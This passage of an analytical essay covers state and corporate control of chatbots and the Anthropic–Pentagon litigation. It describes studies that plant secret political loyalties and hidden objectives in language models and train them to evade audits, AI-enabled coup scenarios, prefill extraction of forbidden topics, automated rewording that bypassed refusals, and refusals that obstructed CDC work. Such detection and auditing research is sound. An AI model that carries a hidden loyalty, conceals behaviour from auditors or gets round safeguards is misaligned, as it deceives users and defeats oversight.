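This evidence doesn't prove that the 2023 measures caused the gap. Chinese and American models differ in their training text and methods as well as in the law that applies to them, and Liu and colleagues make no causal claim. When they compared refusals of political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones, the difference between the two countries' models could easily have arisen by chance. The US models also refused only when the request concerned China, apart from one near-zero exception in the invented towns, even though no Chinese regulator assesses them.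 They may have learned that organising a protest in China is dangerous for the organiser. But the gap is much larger in the Chinese models, and the law requires something very similar, so regulation probably explains a large part of it.

The study also can't show which stage produced the refusals, because Liu and colleagues used the companies' own services and counted blocks by a platform's content filter as refusals. On a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian projects such as coups, automated rewording got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' English refusals, although the researchers call these results preliminary.

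### Russian models and a comparison with Google

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked at more countries with a simpler test. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by a politician's name. The requests named 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, but they were unevenly distributed.

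Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian, and most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. The Russian models often gave the same prewritten reply to different questions, which suggests a filter around the model rather than a trained refusal. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT suggested a web search.

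Noels and colleagues also counted omissions. A detail, such as an accusation of war crimes, counted as missing from an answer if at least 80% of the models that answered had mentioned it. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, refused few questions about Chinese figures but left out more of what other models said about them. This is weak evidence of censorship, because most of the models were Western and Wenxiaoyan tends to write short answers. In addition, in the English test of accusations and other statements about crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any detail that met the 80% threshold.

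Among the Western models, Google's Gemini with its default safety filters had the highest refusal rate. It refused most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries. Google seems to have chosen this caution itself, so a model that avoids its home country's politicians isn't necessarily following a government's orders. The models date from 2024, so the results may not describe current versions.

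### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has no general power to approve chatbots, but it buys a lot of software and can set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency drops a model for breaking the principles, the contract must make the vendor pay to remove it.

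The administration argues that taxpayers should not fund models that put ideology above accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Critics reply that the officials who decide what counts as neutral serve an administration with its own political aims. The order itself calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. Ball and Hackemann list the administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as an example of political influence over models in democracies.

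As written, the order is much milder than China's rules. It covers only what agencies buy, and a vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If made public, these disclosures would help anyone checking for a slant. The risk is in enforcement, because no agreed test of neutrality exists and an agency could threaten to cancel a contract over answers its leaders dislike. A developer could sell the government a separate version, but maintaining two costs more, so a change made for federal customers might reach everyone else.

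### Anthropic's two limits

In the largest American dispute over control of a model, the government wanted fewer restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

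In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on how the model is used.

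Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He said the company had never objected to particular military operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

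Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and wrote that the company wanted to approve operational decisions. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Having to call would be a real problem for a commander in a hurry, but granting such exceptions is a much narrower power than approving operations.

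A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. By his account, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military planned to do than about who could rule it out. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as similar to Anthropic's limits as they sound, it is harder to understand why the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's.

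### Where Anthropic's control lay

The two limits were promises in a contract. They were not implemented at any stage of the control stack, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts.

Anthropic also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would have tested before use. Anthropic's remaining influence came from earlier training, because the refusals it had trained into the model stayed in the weights.

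Such refusals can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, and the court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

### Two courts, two statutes

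Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each declaration in a different court. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

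The government weakened its own argument. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he labelled it a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

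On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

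The appeals court treated the developer's own control of the model as the risk. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the court noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access after delivery therefore did not settle the case, because it had already trained the model. The majority was also concerned that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

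This concern resembles Ball and Hackemann's worry about developers. The Pentagon was running a model that someone else had trained, and could not be certain what the model would refuse to do. Unlike an ordinary user, the Pentagon could test the model, negotiate over the terms and choose another supplier.

The reasoning could apply widely, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In a petition for rehearing filed on October 13, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. However, the law also required the Pentagon to show that no less restrictive measure was available, and the majority accepted that it had.

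On November 18, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit to reject Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, as ongoing in November.

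For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on November 20 that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. These categories are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

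Anthropic has so far kept both limits, so it lost business under government pressure but the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. But Anthropic had other customers, and its shares had begun trading the day before, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. Refusing would have been much harder for a start-up that depended on one government contract. Even Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the dispute became public.

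### States that must adapt someone else's model

The United States and China can put pressure on companies that train frontier models within their borders. Most governments have no such company. They can regulate foreign services and threaten to block them, but a developer may leave a small market rather than retrain its model. These governments can instead adapt an open-weight model or build a model smaller than the frontier ones. A European state could build one for roughly the cost of TildeOpen.

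AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, worked with the Chinese company Alibaba to adapt the company's Qwen3-32B model, using more than 100 billion tokens of text in Southeast Asian languages. It released the result, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, in 2025. The programme aimed to serve languages that the leading models handle badly, and it let anyone download the model, so this is an example of a government's capacity to adapt a model and not of misuse.

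Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. The computation would cost about $36,000 on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 30% of peak speed. Preparing the text and paying the staff would cost far more, but nearly every government could afford the total. A ministry that only wanted to change the model's answers on a few hundred political subjects would need much less training, as Perplexity's R1 1776 showed.

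Adaptation also has a disadvantage for the state, which inherits the original developer's choices along with the weights. Liu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American. Together, the models refused 37% of requests about China and 22% of those about foreign countries. A government that builds on a foreign model may pass another state's sensitivities on to its own citizens unless its staff look for them.

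A state that can command a frontier developer gets a better product than it would by adapting an open model, along with a large existing audience and a company that keeps the controls up to date. The advantage of adapting an open model is that the state can do it in private. Ball and Hackemann mention politically aligned national models but don't say whether any of them were built from somebody else's weights.

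### Why a government might not just ban chatbots

An authoritarian government could block every chatbot it dislikes, which would be simpler than controlling chatbots' answers. A ban requires no model training and would also block answers the censors did not anticipate. If bans worked well enough, the dual use of alignment methods would matter less.

A ban on language models deprives the country's businesses, schools and army of a useful technology. It also gives the government no influence over people who get round the block or run a downloaded model at home. An approved chatbot can do ordinary work while avoiding forbidden subjects, and it can present the official view to people who asked about something else. China both blocks foreign services that don't comply and regulates the services that remain. The ban makes the controls more effective, because users have fewer other models to compare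 the answers with.

### How much courts can prevent

A constitution that protects speech helps developers resist government control. Anthropic sued the US government during a war and won a ruling that struck down most of the government's measures against the company. A Chinese developer would have little chance of winning a similar case against China's internet regulator.

The protection was slow and incomplete. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the active military conflict, according to the Clearinghouse. Lin's final ruling came six months after the original orders, and the two courts then reached different results on the same facts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Even if a court stops the government from punishing a company for criticism, officials can still choose to buy only from companies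 that accept their terms.

Courts also need someone to bring a case and evidence to support it. Anthropic could cite months of emails and posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked it by name. According to the undisputed account of the February meeting, Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If an official privately asks a company to change how its chatbot answers a political question, and the company agrees, neither has a reason to sue. Affected users would have to discover the request before they could challenge it.

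## What companies can do in secret, and who could detect it

A frontier developer can slant its chatbot without a request from an official. It already has the access, computing power and skill for every stage of the control stack, so the resource requirements rated in Ball and Hackemann's table hardly constrain it. It may still hold back because its leaders see nothing to gain, staff might refuse or tell outsiders, a law forbids it, or customers would leave.

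The law is a weak check in the United States. The First Amendment would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but Ball and Hackemann note that it may partly protect a company that manipulates its own model. The EU restricts some kinds of manipulation, but regulators have to detect it before they can act, and customers have to know about it before they can leave over it.

### How many people have to know

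One person with the right permission can change a system prompt, as xAI's accounts of the Grok incidents suggest. Rewriting the principles used in post-training takes a few people, and briefing human raters involves many more. A single engineer might add terms to a pre-training filter, but colleagues would have months to notice the change before the model was released.

AI agents could do some of this work in place of staff, but somebody has to tell them what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, argues that the company could therefore search the messages people send to its agents for signs of secret changes. This would work better against an engineer than against an executive who controls the logs.

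*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to models, similarly distinguishes between engineers and executives. Engineers have direct access to the data and the weights, and attract little attention. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully than pre-training data, because they expect attacks to come from the public web.

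Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a dataset, a filter or the model in service. Logs that nobody can alter should record who approved a new model and how it is meant to behave. The company should also compare the running model's digital fingerprint with that of the version it tested. This check would expose a swapped model, but not one that the approvers had misunderstood. They concede that many of these measures slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

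A written rule may not be enough, since xAI already had a review process for prompts when somebody bypassed it in May 2025. Requiring two signatures does little to restrain an owner who can dismiss both signatories. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to the training pipeline, including for executives.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write a record before each important decision, naming who is making it and preserving any objections. These records would cover early choices, such as what to filter, as well as the final release. An outside supervisor would see the objectors' names but the public would not, so a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

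They write that at most developers today, outsiders can warn or publish but can't stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI committed to do the same. Evaluators with that access might see the guidelines and data behind a model's slant, but they still couldn't block a release.

Employees sometimes speak out. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company and said publicly that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both were talking about the dangers of AI in general, so their cases don't show that someone would expose a small political edit. People with full access can also miss things. OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from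 the company's own AI agents in May 2026, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

### Hidden loyalties

Beyond giving a model a slant, a developer could train it to serve one person or group while appearing neutral. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls this a secret loyalty if someone caused it on purpose and the people who use or inspect the model haven't been told. A password may activate the loyalty, or the model may look for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation. The model may take one fixed action or choose its own actions. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions resembled such a loyalty, but xAI said the behavior was unintended.

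*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how secretly loyal AI models could help someone seize power illegally. Such a person has always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do those jobs, the leader needs fewer willing people. A government would presumably not knowingly let machines loyal to a company's chief executive control its army, but it might buy models whose loyalty it could not detect. Models that help train their successors could pass the loyalty on.

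Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether a limited loyalty of this kind can be planted and then detected. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage a user to act, even violently, when the user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. Otherwise they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

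The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the user lacked those views or the politician was someone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, training the largest model would cost about $30 in chip time, according to the training rule.

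Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor could find the loyalty by questioning the models. They tried five techniques, including asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty didn't detect it, and neither did auditors who knew what kind of user triggered it. None of about 3,150 answers across seven versions of the model revealed the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped a little, but even the best result was only 5 revealing answers out of 30.

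These models are much smaller than frontier models, and their loyalty is very narrow. Training in a simple trigger phrase took fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* doubts that a broad loyalty, where the model works out for itself what would help its beneficiary, would be as easy to train as a trigger.

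Later training is another obstacle to planting a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a loyalty planted nine months into a year of training could disappear in the last three. The attacker would have to plant it at the end or teach the model to resist correction, but training may have no end, because developers keep updating models after release. A company's leaders could plant the loyalty again after each update, but each attempt would give others another chance to notice.

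A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* raised a different doubt, which is that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI systems not to take power for themselves, with few people left to keep them in check. This gives a careful leader reason to hesitate, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway.

A hidden loyalty used for propaganda is hard to detect if the model favours a politician only in rare conversations, but then it influences few people. To sway millions of voters, the model has to show its preference in many conversations, which anyone can collect and compare.

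### Steering users towards a product

Most companies are more likely to misuse alignment controls to make money than to stage a coup. A company could make its assistant recommend the company's other products, favour advertisers without disclosing it, or speak badly of a competitor.

Researchers have built small versions of this. In one test from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model had a covert instruction to book flights only on American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained one model to promote itself when summarising information and another to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of these models was a commercial product, so they show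 what a company could do but not whether any company does it.

A biased recommendation is hard to spot in one conversation, because a more expensive flight may have better times. An auditor could make the same bookings through several assistants, or swap the airlines' names and prices. If a neutral assistant chose one airline for 30% of trips and a biased one chose it for 40%, about 350 bookings from each would usually reveal the difference. The auditor would still have to work out whether the owner had trained the preference in or the model had picked it up from the web, where people may like that airline.

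Secretly steering users for profit is misuse under Ball and Hackemann's definition if it harms users who can't see it or object. A label saying the airline paid for its place would remove much of the secrecy.

### What outsiders can find

A published or leaked system prompt is easy to read, and users have caught several bad instructions that way. It does not show how the model was trained, and readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

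Testing a model's answers can reveal a slant introduced at any stage. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political bias the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. They think the main obstacle to such testing by governments is a lack of staff and test sets, and they warn that officials could politicise the tests.

#### Mapping what a model avoids

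A test set covers only the subjects its makers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for other subjects a model refuses to discuss. The program forces the model's reply to begin with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue. It takes up to ten terms from the resulting list, removes duplicates and has the model write six requests about each. If the model refuses at least half of the requests about a term, the program counts that term as forbidden. It then uses the terms it has found as starting points for further searches.

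In a test on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published what they trained it to refuse, the program found 83% of the 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 77%, so the gain was small. The program was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

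Rager and colleagues also searched a model of that size from Perplexity's R1 1776 family. The normal version did not show the old censorship, but a compressed copy, which stored the weights less precisely, still refused to discuss some topics the Party considers sensitive. Companies often compress models to save money, so an auditor needs to test the exact version that users get.

The method works only where the auditor can write the beginning of the model's reply, which many services don't allow. It looks for refusals, so a model that answers every question with a slant would pass.

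#### Looking for a planted objective

In the best-known experiment on finding a hidden objective, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access is at a serious disadvantage.

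Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 altered versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose their hidden behaviours. The auditor had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

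The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. Its best tool raised this to 58% by having a second model write many fragments of text, which the altered model continued outside the usual chat format. Examining the models' internals helped less. One technique meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because they then admitted to faults they didn't have.

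Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and a company with something to hide could choose a method that made detection harder. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents that described them as having it, and the best tool exposed more than 80% of these. Others had learned it from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the more effective of two kinds of training. The average success rate on those was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

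Access to the weights may still be useful despite these results, because the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025 and often used its tools badly. In one case, a tool that read the audited model's internal activity gave a strong clue by pointing to programming contests, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might have followed up the clue.

#### Opening the model

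*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* reports a more encouraging result for inspecting weights. Its method describes a model's internal activity using patterns the model shares with a set of reference models, then examines what is left over. In the models that promoted the dessert or one of two other odd causes, the leftover activity contained patterns linked to the planted objective. Suppressing those patterns strongly enough stopped the promotion completely.

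The researchers already had prompts that brought out the behaviour, and they used the answers to find the patterns. This method could help an auditor confirm a suspected loyalty and trace its cause inside the model, but finding a loyalty that nobody suspects is harder.

#### Reading the training data

The training data may be the best place to look for something planted in post-training. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyal conversations into ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were planted. When about 3% was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of them was planted.

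An 8-billion-parameter model could read a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each in about 15 hours on one H100, for $30. Checking the false alarms would cost more. In Lamerton and Roger's samples, about 2% of the harmless conversations also got the highest rating. At that rate, people would have to check about 20,000 false alarms in a million conversations, which would take one person two months at a minute each.

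Some planted data looks harmless, however. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 paper in which a language model failed to filter out the planted examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. A dishonest company could also give auditors a clean copy of the data. To rule this out, the auditors would need proof that the data they saw produced the deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest training runs that an outsider could repeat exactly, but say this needs more research.

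### Testing for a known beneficiary

Auditors could narrow the search by starting with the people a model might be secretly loyal to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or up to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training. The author considers either number manageable.

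Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic because an auditor must also guess what triggers the loyalty. They used 20 automated conversations for each combination of beneficiary and condition. At that rate, testing 25 possible beneficiaries under 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations, which a large developer or a government could afford. Testing 2,000 would take 4 million, and a clever attacker might still have chosen a condition that isn't among the 100.

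Ordinary models can also look loyal under enough pressure from a test. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor was given both the politician's name and the condition, the smallest model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. Auditors therefore need to repeat each test with other names and on unaltered models.

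### Verifiable alignment

Ball and Hackemann want users to be able to check which values a company has trained into a model and what information it suppresses. They propose that developers disclose their policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. For developers that won't cooperate, they want standard tests of censorship and political bias that cover the whole world and measure more than left-right leaning.

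Disclosure could cover every stage, since auditors would see the filters, the post-training data and the system prompts. But it works only if the company hands over everything, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a developer may be beyond the law's reach or that the state itself may be misusing the model.

Outsiders can run standard tests without the company's cooperation. These tests can detect a slant introduced at any stage, but it is hard to determine from the results which stage caused it. A company could train its model to do well on a published test and leave other subjects slanted. To catch this, auditors would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

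"Verifiable" is too strong a word for what these tests can show. They can reveal that a model is slanted on the subjects they cover, but a clean result doesn't rule out a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a certificate of alignment could give a company a competitive advantage. If so, a company whose model has a well-hidden loyalty would also have a reason to seek a certificate.

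### A choice of models

Their other main proposal is to keep many competing models available, because they think no single model will ever be neutral. Users could then compare answers and leave a company they distrust. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that market pressure may deal with loyalties a company admits to, but argues that secret ones need technical defences because they are designed to escape such scrutiny.

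Competition between developers can still help uncover secrets. One person is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in every developer's models, so a government could buy models from several companies and have the models check each other's work. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend this. A disagreement would give investigators a place to start looking, though it would not show which model was at fault.

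Comparing models works best for detecting changes that one company makes alone, in its prompts, post-training or data filters. It works less well on slants that a law imposes on every developer in a country, or on slants from the public web, because competitors train on much of the same text. Models with different names may also share an origin. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that Rager and colleagues searched was built on Meta's Llama, as was the Perplexity model, so a loyalty hidden in Llama could have passed to both.

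The choice of models may also shrink. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others as AI progress speeds up. Weaker models could still expose a crude political slant in the leading model's answers, but they might not be able to judge its most advanced work.
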